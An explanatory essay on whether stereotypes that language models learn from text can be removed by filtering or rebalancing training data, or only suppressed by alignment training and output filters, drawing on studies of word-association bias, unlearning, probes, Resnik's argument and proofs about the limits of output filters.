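# Can training-data biases be filtered out of language models, or only suppressed by guardrails?

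## What a language model learns from text, and where filters and guardrails act

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a huge quantity of human writing, and along with grammar and facts it learns the writers' habits, including their stereotypes and hostility. Developers can change the text before the model learns from it, or they can let the model learn from all of it and then add measures that keep unwanted patterns from showing. Researchers disagree about how far the first approach can go, and about whether the second removes the unwanted patterns or only hides them.

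Bias, in this discussion, means a learned tendency to treat or describe people differently by group, or to lean one way in judgement, where that is unwarranted or harmful. (Machine learning researchers also use the word for any prior leaning, good or bad, so a claim that "bias is unavoidable" needs reading with some care.)

### From predicting words to answering questions

Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) rather than looking up the answer. The software picks a token, adds it to the sentence and runs the model again. During training, the software feeds the model real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token slightly more probable next time. Developers repeat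 this over billions or trillions of tokens. This stage, called pretraining, is the first and by far the largest part of training.

A language model learns grammar and the names of capital cities because they help it predict text, not because anyone writes them into it. It learns less obvious things for the same reason. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a page that begins "What is 347 × 28?" and goes on to a worked solution. A model needs some procedure for multiplying to predict the rest of that page well. If the text is a quarrel on a web forum, it needs some representation of the people quarrelling, including their aims and tempers.

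Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text in whatever way the preceding text makes likely. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, as on an exam paper. To turn it into a well-behaved assistant, developers then apply alignment training, which uses examples, human preferences or rewards. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024), the computational linguist Philip Resnik describes the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or rank sample answers from the model. Developers use these ratings to build a second model that estimates how much people would like a given answer, then adjust the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

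Alignment training also penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. Without that penalty, training can produce gibberish that scores highly, and it can damage abilities that were very expensive to acquire. So alignment training begins with everything that pretraining put into the model and, by design, keeps most of it. Consistent with this, Marks and colleagues point out that tools which pick out concepts in a base model's internal activity usually still work on the assistant that developers make from it.

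### One stereotype, from web page to answer

One example is the stereotype that nurses are women. In English text, as Resnik notes, the word "nurse" occurs in sentences with "she" or "her" far more often than its meaning alone would explain. The stereotype lies in the proportion of such sentences, hardly any of which are hostile or even about gender. "The nurse said she would be back in a minute" is an ordinary sentence and may well be true.

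Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, showed that proportions of this kind are enough. They worked with GloVe, an older technique that gives each word a vector, here a list of 300 numbers, based on counts of the other words that occur within ten words of it. Words that keep similar company get similar vectors. The three researchers did not build the vectors themselves. They downloaded a ready-made set, which its makers had derived from 840 billion tokens of web text, and measured how much closer a word lay to one group of words than to another:

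$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Here $w$ might be the vector for "nurse", $A$ a set of female words and $B$ a set of male words, and the cosine measures how similar two vectors are. The team based the experiment on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts. The vectors reproduced every human association the team tested. Some were harmless, such as flower names being closer than insect names to pleasant words. But European-American names were also closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, and male names were closer to career words and female names to family words. These three effects were large (1.50, 1.41 and 1.81 on a scale where 0.8 counts as large), although the team warned against comparing their sizes directly with those from human subjects.

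Across 50 occupations, a scaled version of this score for closeness to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in the occupation who were women. The vectors contained a fairly accurate labour statistic, which explains much of the later difficulty in removing bias. This statistic becomes a bias when a system applies it to a particular person, as translation software did at the time. Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, a news article about the study, describes Google Translate turning two Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse".

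GloVe is history now, and it could not write a sentence. But pretraining draws on the same statistics with much more context. Where the training text usually continues "The nurse said that" with "she", a model that gives "she" the higher probability predicts better, so training pushes it that way. Between the web page and a chatbot's answer, a developer has four places to intervene:

1. Dropping text. A data filter, which may be a list of rules or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), discards documents or passages before training. It could throw out a rant about male nurses. The sentence about the nurse who would be back in a minute would presumably stay.
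2. Rebalancing or labelling text. The developer keeps the material but changes its proportions, for instance by adding copies of nurse sentences with "he" in them, or puts a tag on objectionable documents so that the model can learn to associate the content with the tag.
3. Alignment training. Raters mark down answers that assume a nurse's sex, and training makes such answers less likely.
4. Output filtering. A separate program checks the finished answer and blocks or replaces it if something is wrong. *AI Insights*, a set of guidance pages from the UK government, also describes a milder setting in which the filter passes suspicious answers to a human reviewer.

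Work on the training text is based on the old programmers' rule "junk in, junk out". Alignment training and output filters, both usually called guardrails, come after pretraining.

Guardrails change how models behave. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 models openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the base models produced completions that favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did.

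Finished chatbots, however, often still call a nurse "she" when a text doesn't give the nurse's gender. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite short texts, once as journalism and once as humour. It used the April 2025 versions of both models, which are now old. If a text gave a person's pronouns as "he" or "she", the chatbots got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. If it gave no gender, they often supplied one based on word statistics, and for occupations with a stereotype attached they followed the stereotype, using "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. An earlier test of 22 models, *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), found much the same when the models completed neutral sentences about 40 occupations.

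### Bias without insults, and bias that does not show

None of those rewrites was rude. Toxicity is openly insulting, hateful or threatening language, which is a separate matter from bias. Researchers usually measure it with a classifier that scores each text. Someone who swears at a bus driver for being late produces toxic language with no bias in it. Biased language can also be polite. The survey *Safeguarding large language models* gives the example of the early model GPT-3, which might answer a question about who is likely to be a secretary with "She is likely to be a secretary". A toxicity score would not register the bias in that answer. Results about toxicity therefore do not carry over to bias, though people often discuss the two as one problem.

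A language model's bias is explicit if it appears when someone asks directly about a group, and implicit if it appears only indirectly, in word associations, reactions to dialect or decisions about individuals. The terms come from psychology. People who sincerely support equal treatment may still make stereotyped associations.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found both conditions in one system, OpenAI's GPT-4. On a standard set of questions that invite a stereotyped guess, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that it lacked the information to answer. The team then gave it a list of words and asked it to write "black" or "white" after each one. In a typical reply, all eight pleasant words got "white" and all eight unpleasant words got "black". The score for such a list is the share of the first group's words that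 fit its stereotype, plus the same share for the second group, minus 1. An even split scores 0, and GPT-4's reply scores 1, the maximum.

Bai and colleagues also asked models to make decisions, such as which of two candidates should apply for which job, because a word association may harm nobody until something depends on it. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretary job and the white candidate for the executive job. Across the eight models in the study, the decisions were less biased than the associations but mostly favored the same groups. The team ran these tests in spring 2024 on models that are now old, but the gap between open and hidden bias has persisted. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models showed no bias when asked openly, but most still associated negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

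### How to tell removal from suppression

The suspicion that guardrails only cover up what a model has learned dates back at least to February 2023, some ten weeks after ChatGPT launched. That month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called its guardrails "nothing more than lipstick on an amoral pig" in *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness*, an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. He argued that they responded to surface similarity between texts and depended entirely on the data behind them. His evidence was a handful of prompts, most of them from correspondents, that had led ChatGPT to produce violent or conspiratorial text. These outputs showed that the patterns were still in that version of ChatGPT, but not that every guardrail must leave them there. Settling that question requires a stricter definition of what it means for a pattern to remain in a model.

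Four tests can check a language model for bias. The simplest is to ask it directly, for example, whether men are worse nurses than women. This is also the weakest, because alignment training targets such questions.

Indirect tests, such as word lists, rewriting tasks and choices between candidates, are harder for a model to pass. Research on "unlearning", the attempt to delete particular knowledge from a model, shows how much the form of a question can matter. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tried to erase 18 topics, including Harry Potter, from two small models. After one established method was applied, Gemma answered only 7% of open questions about the erased topics correctly. When given four options, it chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so it could still recognise some answers it no longer produced.

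In the third test, researchers record a model's internal activity and search it for a representation, a pattern of activity that stands for a concept. They often use a probe, a small separate program trained to read the concept off the activity. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show in *Hidden, Not Deleted* why a concept's absence from the output proves little about whether the model still represents it. They froze the first layer of a network far smaller than a language model, then trained the network to stop reporting one feature of its input. Its detection score for that feature fell to 0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number, the offset that sets how strong a signal must be before the output responds, raised the score to 0.815. When training could also change the first layer, restoring the offset no longer worked and a simple probe fell almost to chance,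 but more flexible predictors still found traces of the feature. A probe's failure to find a concept is therefore much weaker evidence than a success.

Finally, researchers can retrain the model lightly and see whether the pattern comes back. Suslik and colleagues retrained their edited models on a few paragraphs about the erased topic. With earlier erasure methods, Llama's accuracy climbed back to between 70% and 76%. When they also edited the embeddings, the vectors through which words enter the model, accuracy reached only 35%, so erasure can go deeper than it usually does.

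Whether retraining restores a pattern that was edited out of a model depends on the retraining text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a secret out of a model, but a probe could still read it perfectly. The secret returned after a single training step on the secret itself, while training on text that did not include it left it suppressed. Because any model will learn a secret if trained on it for long enough, the edited model should be compared with one that never held the secret. If the edited model learns it much faster, the edit had not removed it.

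These experiments concern facts, secrets and toy features. A stereotype is more diffuse than any of them, but the same logic applies. A pattern is removed if it is absent under direct questions, under indirect questions and inside the model, and does not return after a little further training. It is suppressed if it no longer shows under direct questions but shows up in at least one of the other tests. Suppression can still be worth having, since a guardrail that holds protects the person using the chatbot even if the pattern remains in the model. These four tests are the standard for all the evidence that follows, and a study that uses only direct questions cannot distinguish removal from suppression.

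## The argument that bias cannot be separated from the rest of human text

The nurse example comes from an article in which Resnik argues that developers cannot remove harmful bias from large language models as currently designed, because the models learn prejudice the same way they learn everything useful. He posted a preprint in June 2024, and the journal *Computational Linguistics* published the article in September 2025. It is a position paper without experiments, so its case depends on its reasoning, and some steps are much stronger than others.

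### From matching text to absorbing prejudice

The argument treats a language as a probability distribution over strings of words. "The nurse was tired" has a higher probability in English than "The nurse was purple", and "Was the tired nurse the" has almost none. A language model is a second distribution, which developers try to bring as close as possible to the first. In pretraining, closeness is the only measure of a good model. Nobody has access to the true distribution, so developers use a very large sample of real text. The loss measures how improbable the tokens of that sample are under the model, on average, and pretraining reduces it.

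A model cannot reach a low loss by memorising sentences, because most of the sentences it will have to predict are new. It has to learn the hidden structure that makes some sentences more likely than others. People who write English know its grammar, have a rough idea of how physical objects behave and hold opinions about their neighbours, and all of this shapes what they write. Resnik thinks it "would be shocking" if a model that predicts human writing so well had not captured important parts of what is in people's heads, though the structure inside the model need not be a copy of it.

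This structure includes connections that no sentence states. His example is *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae, which rarely appear in the same text, but both often appear near the word "outnumbered" because Victor Hugo's insurgents and the Spartans each faced a far larger army. A model can link the two through that shared word, or through much longer chains of associated words. So an association can remain even if a developer deletes every sentence that expresses it directly.

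Resnik next says bluntly that "a lot of what's in people's heads sucks". Racial and gender stereotypes help shape what people write, just as grammar does. A model that learns the structure behind human writing will learn the stereotypes too, unless something in training marks them as different. Resnik claims that nothing does, and uses three statements about nurses to show why.

"A nurse is a kind of healthcare worker" is true by definition, at least in the ordinary modern sense of "nurse." "A nurse is likely to wear blue clothing at work" happens to be true, but hospitals could switch to green. Nobody minds if a person or a program uses that fact to guess who in a corridor is a nurse. "A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion" also happens to be true, because most nurses are women, but people object to using this fact the same way. A party guest who assumes that the women in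 dresses are nurses and the men in suits are not has behaved badly, even if the odds favor his guesses.

A model encounters all three regularities in the same form, as words that occur with "nurse". According to Resnik, a model that learns only from which words occur together has "no basis for distinguishing" a definition from a harmless regularity, or a harmless regularity from an unacceptable one.

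He thinks guardrails cannot repair this afterwards, and he compares the whole effort to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. Raters in alignment training follow instructions that developers wrote, so the process replaces the biases of a vast number of writers with those of far fewer raters, and neither set is well understood. Norms also change. He points out that during the Great Depression people looked down on those who wore glasses. Alignment training also penalizes the model for straying from the base model, which preserves prejudice along with everything else.

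### What the loss rewards

A small calculation puts numbers on the pressure towards a stereotype. Suppose the training text contains 100 sentences of the form "The nurse said ___ was tired", of which 88 have "she" in the gap and 12 have "he". If a model gives "she" the probability $p$ and "he" the rest, its average loss on the gap is

$$L(p)=-0.88\ln p-0.12\ln(1-p)$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The loss is lowest at $p=0.88$, where the model matches the text exactly. There it is about 0.37. A model that treats the sexes evenly, with $p=0.5$, has a loss of 0.69. So training pushes the even-handed model towards the stereotype.

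The loss also penalizes exaggeration. A model that gives "she" 99% has a loss of 0.56, worse than the one that gives it 88%. Exaggeration can enter later, when the software turns probabilities into words. If it always picks the most likely word, it writes "she" every time. A commenter on *Stochastic parrots extended*, a 2024 post about the preprint on the linguistics blog Language Log, made the same point about pictures of nurses and doctors. The most probable nurse is always a woman and the most probable doctor always a man, which the commenter said "seems very wrong" even if the underlying proportions are accurate.

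The link between "nurse" and "she" is a functional feature, meaning a pattern in text that helps a model predict what comes next. Training rewards a model for learning such patterns, even if they are useless or harmful to the person who later uses the chatbot. Spelling rules are also functional features, and so is the tone of a message, since an angry message makes an angry reply more likely.

A data filter can remove every objectionable sentence about nurses and still leave the association between nurses and "she" almost unchanged. Suppose a text contains 100 unobjectionable sentences about nurses, 88 of which use "she", and ten sneering ones, all of which use "she". Removing the ten sneering sentences would lower the share that use "she" only from 89% (98 of 110) to 88% (88 of 100).

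Rebalancing acts on the proportion itself. If the developer adds 76 sentences with "he", the text has 88 of each, and the even-handed model now has the lowest loss:

| Probability the model gives "she" | Loss with 88 "she" and 12 "he" | Loss with 88 "she" and 88 "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 88% | 0.37 | 1.12 |
| 99% | 0.56 | 2.31 |

The loss is lowest when a model matches the proportions the developer puts into the text, whether or not those proportions reflect stereotypes. A model trained on the second set would have a higher loss if it were biased.

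Real text is harder to balance than a single template. In the Maryland Today interview *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems 'Whack-a-Mole'-Style, UMD Researcher Says*, Resnik mentions other words that tend to appear around nurses, such as "gentle" and "pretty". If a developer balances the pronouns, "gentle" still appears near both "nurse" and "she", and a model may relearn part of the link between them from that. Measuring how much of the link returns would require experiments that rebalance text.

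The calculation also applies to a sentence with no surrounding text. In a story about a nurse called Thomas, a good predictor would use the name to choose the pronoun. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that the correlation between pronoun choices and cultural stereotypes disappeared once the test sentences had some surrounding discourse. Isolated sentences like the nurse example may therefore overstate how much a stereotype affects a model's choices in longer text, though they still fairly represent what a model does without other context.

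### Two formulas, one of them upside down

Resnik also tries to say exactly what bias is. He gives two formulas, both built on the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The first formula is

$$B=D\big(P_f(o\mid a;X)\,\|\,P_f(o;X)\big)^{-1}$$

$f$ is any person or program that turns an input $a$ into an output $o$, and $X$ stands for its internal workings. The first distribution describes what $f$ does with $a$, and the second describes what it tends to do regardless of input. For a doctor who prescribes antibiotics regardless of symptoms, the two distributions are identical, so the divergence between them is zero and its inverse, the bias, is infinite.

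This is bias in the neutral sense of a prior leaning, and it misses stereotypes altogether. A model that writes "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers pays close attention to its input, so it gets a low score. The second formula is meant to capture harm:

$$B_h=D\big(P_f(o\mid r_f(a);X)\,\|\,P_f(o\mid r_n(a);X)\big)^{-1}$$

The term $r_f(a)$ is everything that $f$ represents about the input, and $r_n(a)$ is the same representation without information that would be wrong to use, such as a person's sex or race. The formula compares how $f$ behaves with that information and how it would behave without it.

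For example, two hiring programs might each recommend a certain candidate with a probability of 50% without information about sex. Adding the information that he is a man raises the probability to 51% in the first program and 80% in the second. The divergences are about 0.0002 and 0.19. But the formula takes the inverse, so the nearly fair program scores about 5,000 for harmful bias and the discriminating one about 5, while a program that ignored sex completely would score infinity.

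Resnik can hardly have intended that. The exponent of −1, which makes sense in the first formula, seems to have been carried over into the second by mistake. It appears in the second formula in both the preprint and the journal version. Without the exponent, $D$ alone puts the two programs in the right order.

The slip does little damage to the main argument, because he calls his definitions provisional and does not build on them. The second formula is still instructive, because somebody has to decide what $r_n$ leaves out. In "The nurse said ___ was tired", the only clue to the person's sex is the word "nurse". A model can properly use that word, but word counts cannot determine which part of its meaning the model should ignore.

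### Whether models find the distinctions anyway

The step most open to doubt is the inference that models cannot make the distinctions because training does not supply them. In 2025 the Canadian blogger Stephen Downes questioned whether models really are unable to distinguish between statistical generalisations and patterns that come from meaning. "That's not so clear to me," he wrote, but he did not develop the point.

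Resnik takes up the same objection at the end of his article. He concedes that he has no proof, and contrasts his argument with another researcher's formal proof that language models must hallucinate under plausible assumptions. He then asks critics for a convincing counter-argument or valid evidence, which would not include a model's answers to direct questions. His demand for indirect evidence is reasonable, but it is less reasonable to leave the burden of proof with the critics, because "no basis" is his own claim and a very strong one.

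Text does contain clues to what is true by definition. "The nurse adjusted his glasses" is unremarkable, but a nurse who has nothing to do with healthcare is rare enough in writing to need an explanation. Even a program that only counts words can distinguish a pattern that holds in every context from one with ordinary exceptions.

Some theoretical and experimental work supports this argument. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Someone who has just said the first will seldom add the second, because the listener already knows it. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves that if speakers avoid such redundancy and a model perfectly predicts what they say, the model's probabilities reveal which sentences entail which.

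Real speakers and models fall short of this ideal, so Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The test compares how likely a sentence is after another sentence with how likely it is after itself. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, it detected entailment well above chance, and it generally worked better with models that predicted text better. However, entailed sentences turned out to be more likely than others, the opposite of what the theory predicted. The team found that people repeat themselves far more than the theory allows, often to explain something. The share of sentences entailed by the five before them ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in news articles.

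So models learn entailment at least partly through prediction, and "A nurse is a kind of healthcare worker" is close to an entailment. This is evidence against the broadest version of Resnik's claim, but weaker evidence against the version that matters for bias, because that study didn't test whether the models kept definitions separate from stereotypes.

Veloso and Schütze's *GKnow* (2026) came closer. They compared two kinds of gender prediction in two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. In "The woman is nice, isn't ___", the word "she" follows from the meaning of "woman". In "The nurse is nice, isn't ___", it follows only from a stereotype. For each kind, they looked for the circuit responsible, which is the smallest set of connections inside the model that reproduces at least 80% of its behaviour on the task.

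The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama, the circuit that completes "The nurse identifies as" with "female" fully reproduced the model's performance on "She identifies as". When the researchers switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to Llama's stereotyped predictions, the average probability of the stereotyped answer dropped from 68% to 47%, which would look like a success on an ordinary bias test. But where the word itself determines the gender, the probability of the correct answer also dropped, from 91% to 80%.

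Before the two researchers altered any neurons, Llama treated the two cases differently, at 91% against 68%. Training a model to predict text would produce this difference of degree, since "woman" goes with "she" more reliably than "nurse" does. The researchers did not find a separate mechanism for stereotypes that a developer could remove cleanly.

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to separate gender stereotypes from the meaning of gendered words. They edited the parameters of three Llama models to weaken the influence of 219 stereotyped occupations on the choice between "he" and "she", while preserving the influence of words such as "king" and "queen". They proved that the method would fully preserve the influence of gendered words if the stereotype and gender signals were independent and lay in separate directions inside the model, but they thought the signals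 were unlikely to be independent in practice.

An earlier method that did not protect information about actual gender, applied to Llama 3, cut the influence of stereotypes on the pronoun by 74% and the influence of actual gender by 73%, so it hardly distinguished between the two. With protection, the cuts were 47% and 37%. Across all three models, the new method reduced the influence of stereotypes by roughly half and that of actual gender by between 36% and 40%. The team describes this as preserving factual gender, which overstates the result. Still, the method could not have reduced one signal more than the other if the two were identical.

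It is harder to separate acceptable regularities from unacceptable ones than to separate definitions from mere regularities, because the blue clothes and the dress may have identical statistics. The difference between them is a social norm. Jarek Weckwerth, a commenter on Language Log, concluded that such taboos cannot be learned from data alone, and that people learn them by growing up in a culture.

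But people also write about their norms. The web has many complaints from female surgeons whom patients took for nurses, and many advice columns about avoiding that mistake. To predict such text well, a model needs some representation of which assumptions people resent. Resnik grants that a model can produce language that describes the difference. So the model may well represent the norm, but nothing in pretraining connects that norm to the choice of pronoun. After "The nurse said", the loss is still 0.37 for following the statistics and 0.69 for giving "he" and "she" equal probability, however well the model can discuss sexism elsewhere.

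The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than its title, which is that training on the usual proportions of text does not reward a model for acting on the distinction between fair and unfair generalisations. On sentences like these, it penalises the model for doing so. Whether models can represent the distinction is a separate, empirical question, and the evidence so far suggests that they can, though only partially and not cleanly. This matters in practice because, if a base model already represents the norm, alignment training might only have to connect it to behaviour, which is easier than teaching it from scratch.

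### Statistics, people and harm

Other objectors accept that models learn these patterns but question whether this is a problem. Philip Taylor, a commenter on Language Log, imagined a party attended only by surgeons and nurses. He argued that most of the women there would be nurses, so it must be reasonable to think that any given woman is probably a nurse.

Resnik replied in the same thread, comparing the guest with a bank that refuses a loan because members of the applicant's group default more often. The bank knows other things about the applicant, such as income and past repayments. It could use $\Pr(X\mid G,A,B,C)$, where $X$ is default, $G$ is the group and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the other facts in the file. If it uses only $\Pr(X\mid G)$, it has decided that nothing about the person matters except the group, which can be unfair even when the statistic is correct.

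The reply works well for loans but less well for the nurse sentence. Weckwerth noticed this problem with pictures. Someone who asks for a picture of "a nurse" has supplied no $A$, $B$ or $C$, and the program must draw somebody. Resnik also acknowledged that relying on the group alone is fine for people who wear blue but wrong for some other groups. He offered this as a first attempt he had not fully thought through. It leaves society to choose which groups to protect, which is consistent with his main argument that the norm has to come from outside the statistics.

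Several commenters pointed out that people are biased too, and asked why we should hold machines to a higher standard. Resnik gives two answers. First, developers choose a model's design and can change it, which is not true of human nature. Second, people have long experience with one another's prejudices. Many Black parents in the United States, for example, prepare their children for encounters with the police. Users have no comparable experience with language models, and no reliable way to find out what to expect. The UK government's *AI Insights* adds that one widely used model affects millions of people, who may take its output for objective. These are good reasons to worry about bias in models, but they don't bear on whether it can be removed.

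The evidence that language models cause actual harm is thin. When a reader asked for some, Resnik searched the literature, consulted experts and had trouble finding any systematic study. Nearly everything he found was a laboratory demonstration. He answers that regulators in other fields don't wait for people to be hurt. Signs of danger in early tests can halt a new drug, and even a toaster oven needs a safety label before an American shop will sell it. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it leaves open how much damage the remaining bias does, and so how much a developer should give up to remove the last of it.

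### What "inevitable" depends on

The objection most relevant to data filters concerns the argument's assumptions. At the end of his article, Resnik says he assumes that developers train one general-purpose model on one body of text, that this text is a huge and more or less unsystematic sample of human writing, and that the model has no evidence besides text. He accepts that "selected materials" might produce less bias, and that his conclusion could change if practice did. One of his reviewers put this more favourably, saying that the argument is valid under its assumptions and does not cover models that violate them.

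This means bias is inevitable only under certain conditions, and it leaves more room for cleaning the data than the article's title suggests. Not every selection would help, though. Removing all the hateful documents from a corpus is a form of selection, but the remaining text could still refer to 88 of every 100 nurses as "she". To avoid the bias by selecting data, a developer would have to change the proportions for every association that matters, including the indirect ones, and nobody has a list of those.

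Resnik would rather change what models learn from. He suggests building models that separate a word's stable, standing meaning from what it conveys in a particular context. The standing meaning of "nurse", for example, has nothing to do with gender. Developers could then set rules about which properties a given decision may rely on. He offers no design for such a system and admits that it might be less useful, at least for a time. In the Maryland Today interview, he called fundamental changes unlikely because of the money invested in the present approach.

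The UK government takes a similar view in *AI Insights*, which it updated in March 2026. It calls bias in language models "fundamentally unavoidable" because the models learn from text that contains centuries of prejudice, and it describes the patterns as systematic rather than "random errors that can be filtered out". The nurse calculation supports the claim that the patterns are systematic. The guidance gives no proof or experiment to show that bias is unavoidable, so that claim should not count as independent confirmation.

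The same document also recommends several remedies. It rates further training on examples from underrepresented groups as "high" in bias reduction, and says that as few as 30,000 examples can lower bias scores significantly. Since it treats bias as reducible, "unavoidable" there seems to mean that some bias will always remain and that organisations should keep measuring it, which is a much weaker claim than Resnik's.

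Researchers appear to have cited the article more often than they have rebutted it. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on reducing bias, repeats the article's thesis and its opening fable, in which a scorpion stings the frog carrying it because stinging is in its nature. The paper adds no new argument and qualifies the thesis with "if this is indeed the case". There seems to be no full-length published reply yet, so the best objections are still those Resnik collected from his own readers.

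One objection was that he had stated the obvious, since no human or machine speaks from a neutral position. He has some sympathy with this. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) take the point further, though not in reply to him. They argue that bias means deviation from a standard, which the law can supply for a hiring or lending decision but which is usually missing when a model writes a story or answers a general question. They cite a survey of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of the term. For general uses of language models, they would drop the word and ask instead what position a model speaks from and who put it there.

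A developer who rebalances text like the nurse sentence has to choose a target. Using "she" and "he" equally often treats the sexes alike but misdescribes the profession. Keeping the ratio at 88 to 12 describes the profession but repeats the stereotype. Using "they" throughout avoids the guess, but some readers dislike the style. Each option is unbiased by one standard and biased by another, so a developer has to say which standard applies before claiming to have removed a bias.

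## What an output filter can and cannot catch in principle

An output filter has to apply its standard to one answer at a time. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define such a filter as a function. If $P$ is the set of texts that the provider permits, the filter $F$ treats any text $t$ as follows:

$$F(t)=t\ \text{ when } t\in P,\qquad F(t)=r\ \text{ when } t\notin P$$

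Here $r$ is a permitted replacement, such as "I am unable to answer". An output filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't remove a bias from the model. At best it suppresses the bias, and how well it does so depends on whether a program can identify which texts belong in $P$.

### Rules about wording and rules about meaning

A computer can check exactly whether an answer follows a rule about wording, such as a ban on a list of slurs. Applying a rule about meaning, such as a ban on demeaning anyone for their religion, takes judgement, which providers usually leave to a classifier or a second language model.

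Wording is often a poor guide to harm. In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) note that "redskin" is an insult but also a kind of potato, while "international bankers" can allude to an antisemitic conspiracy theory without using any word that a blocklist would ban. "They should all be killed" looks like a threat on its own, but not when it follows a sentence in which a researcher admits to launching some experiments with a bug in them.

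A rule about meaning can handle such cases if the classifier is good and receives enough of the conversation. Narrow rules help. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, measured how well people agreed when they judged the same dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.53 on whether an answer broke any of several specific rules, but only 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general. Classifiers learn from judgements like these, so more specific questions give them more consistent labels.

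An output filter can in principle catch slurs, threats and statements such as "women don't make good scientists", because the offence is in the answer itself. Blocking the answer keeps it from the user, whatever the model has learned. In practice filters still make mistakes here, but better classifiers and more context can reduce them.

### Two proofs that filters must fail somewhere

No output filter can judge the meaning of every possible output correctly. Glukhov and colleagues consider the case in which a model's answer is a computer program, and the provider permits or forbids it according to what it does when it runs. They apply Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a behaviour that some programs have and others lack. A filter for programs must therefore sometimes pass a forbidden program, block a permitted one or fail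 to reach a verdict.

The theorem assumes an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines and answers of limited length, though they cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the practical problem is hard too. The theorem also doesn't rule out a very cautious filter. A provider could allow only answers from an approved list, which would be safe but would make the model much less useful.

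Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion by considering computing time. They make a standard cryptographic assumption, that some puzzles can't be solved without a set amount of computation. They also assume that the filter is efficient (its running time doesn't explode as texts get longer), sits outside the model, and has no direct access to the truth about what is harmful. On these assumptions, for every language model there is another, about equally fast, that gives harmful answers no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

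The team concludes that developers cannot make an AI system safe by building an intelligent model and leaving judgement to a filter. That is broader than the theorem, which proves that a model can exist for which this approach fails, but leaves open whether any model in use resembles it. In a companion result about filters for users' prompts, they concede that their constructed model may behave in a contrived way. Their reply, which matters to anyone defending a system against attackers, is that contrived weaknesses have a history of turning into real attacks. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that thieves used in 2016 to steal over $60 million.

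Both results concern the worst case, in which a determined user is seeking forbidden material or somebody has built a model to disguise it. They have little bearing on ordinary biased answers, such as a chatbot calling a nurse "she", because nobody is trying to get those past a filter.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. One of their examples of harm that is hard to judge is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics. An expert with enough time could presumably find this bias because the recommendation is in the plan, but many other biases can't be found in the answer at all.

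### A bias that no single answer contains

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer each loan application with one word, "approved" or "declined". The model approves 620 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 540 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants from group B. An output filter checks the answers individually and passes all 2,000. The filter is working as designed, since neither word is offensive and either could be the right decision for a particular applicant.

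The bias is in the rates. A common measure, which *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) also illustrates with loans, is the difference between the two groups' chances of approval:

$$P(\text{approved}\mid A)-P(\text{approved}\mid B)=0.62-0.54=0.08$$

To judge whether chance could explain a gap of 8 percentage points, an auditor compares it with its standard error, the typical size of the random variation in such a gap:

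$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{1000}+\frac{0.54\times0.46}{1000}}\approx0.022$$

The gap is about 3.6 standard errors. If the model treated the groups alike, a gap this large would occur in only about three samples out of 10,000. At group A's rate, 80 more people in group B would have been approved for loans, but nobody can tell from the answers which 80. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) raises the same difficulty about a program that approves 40% of one group and 70% of another, where the unfairness is clear from the totals but very hard to demonstrate with a particular case.

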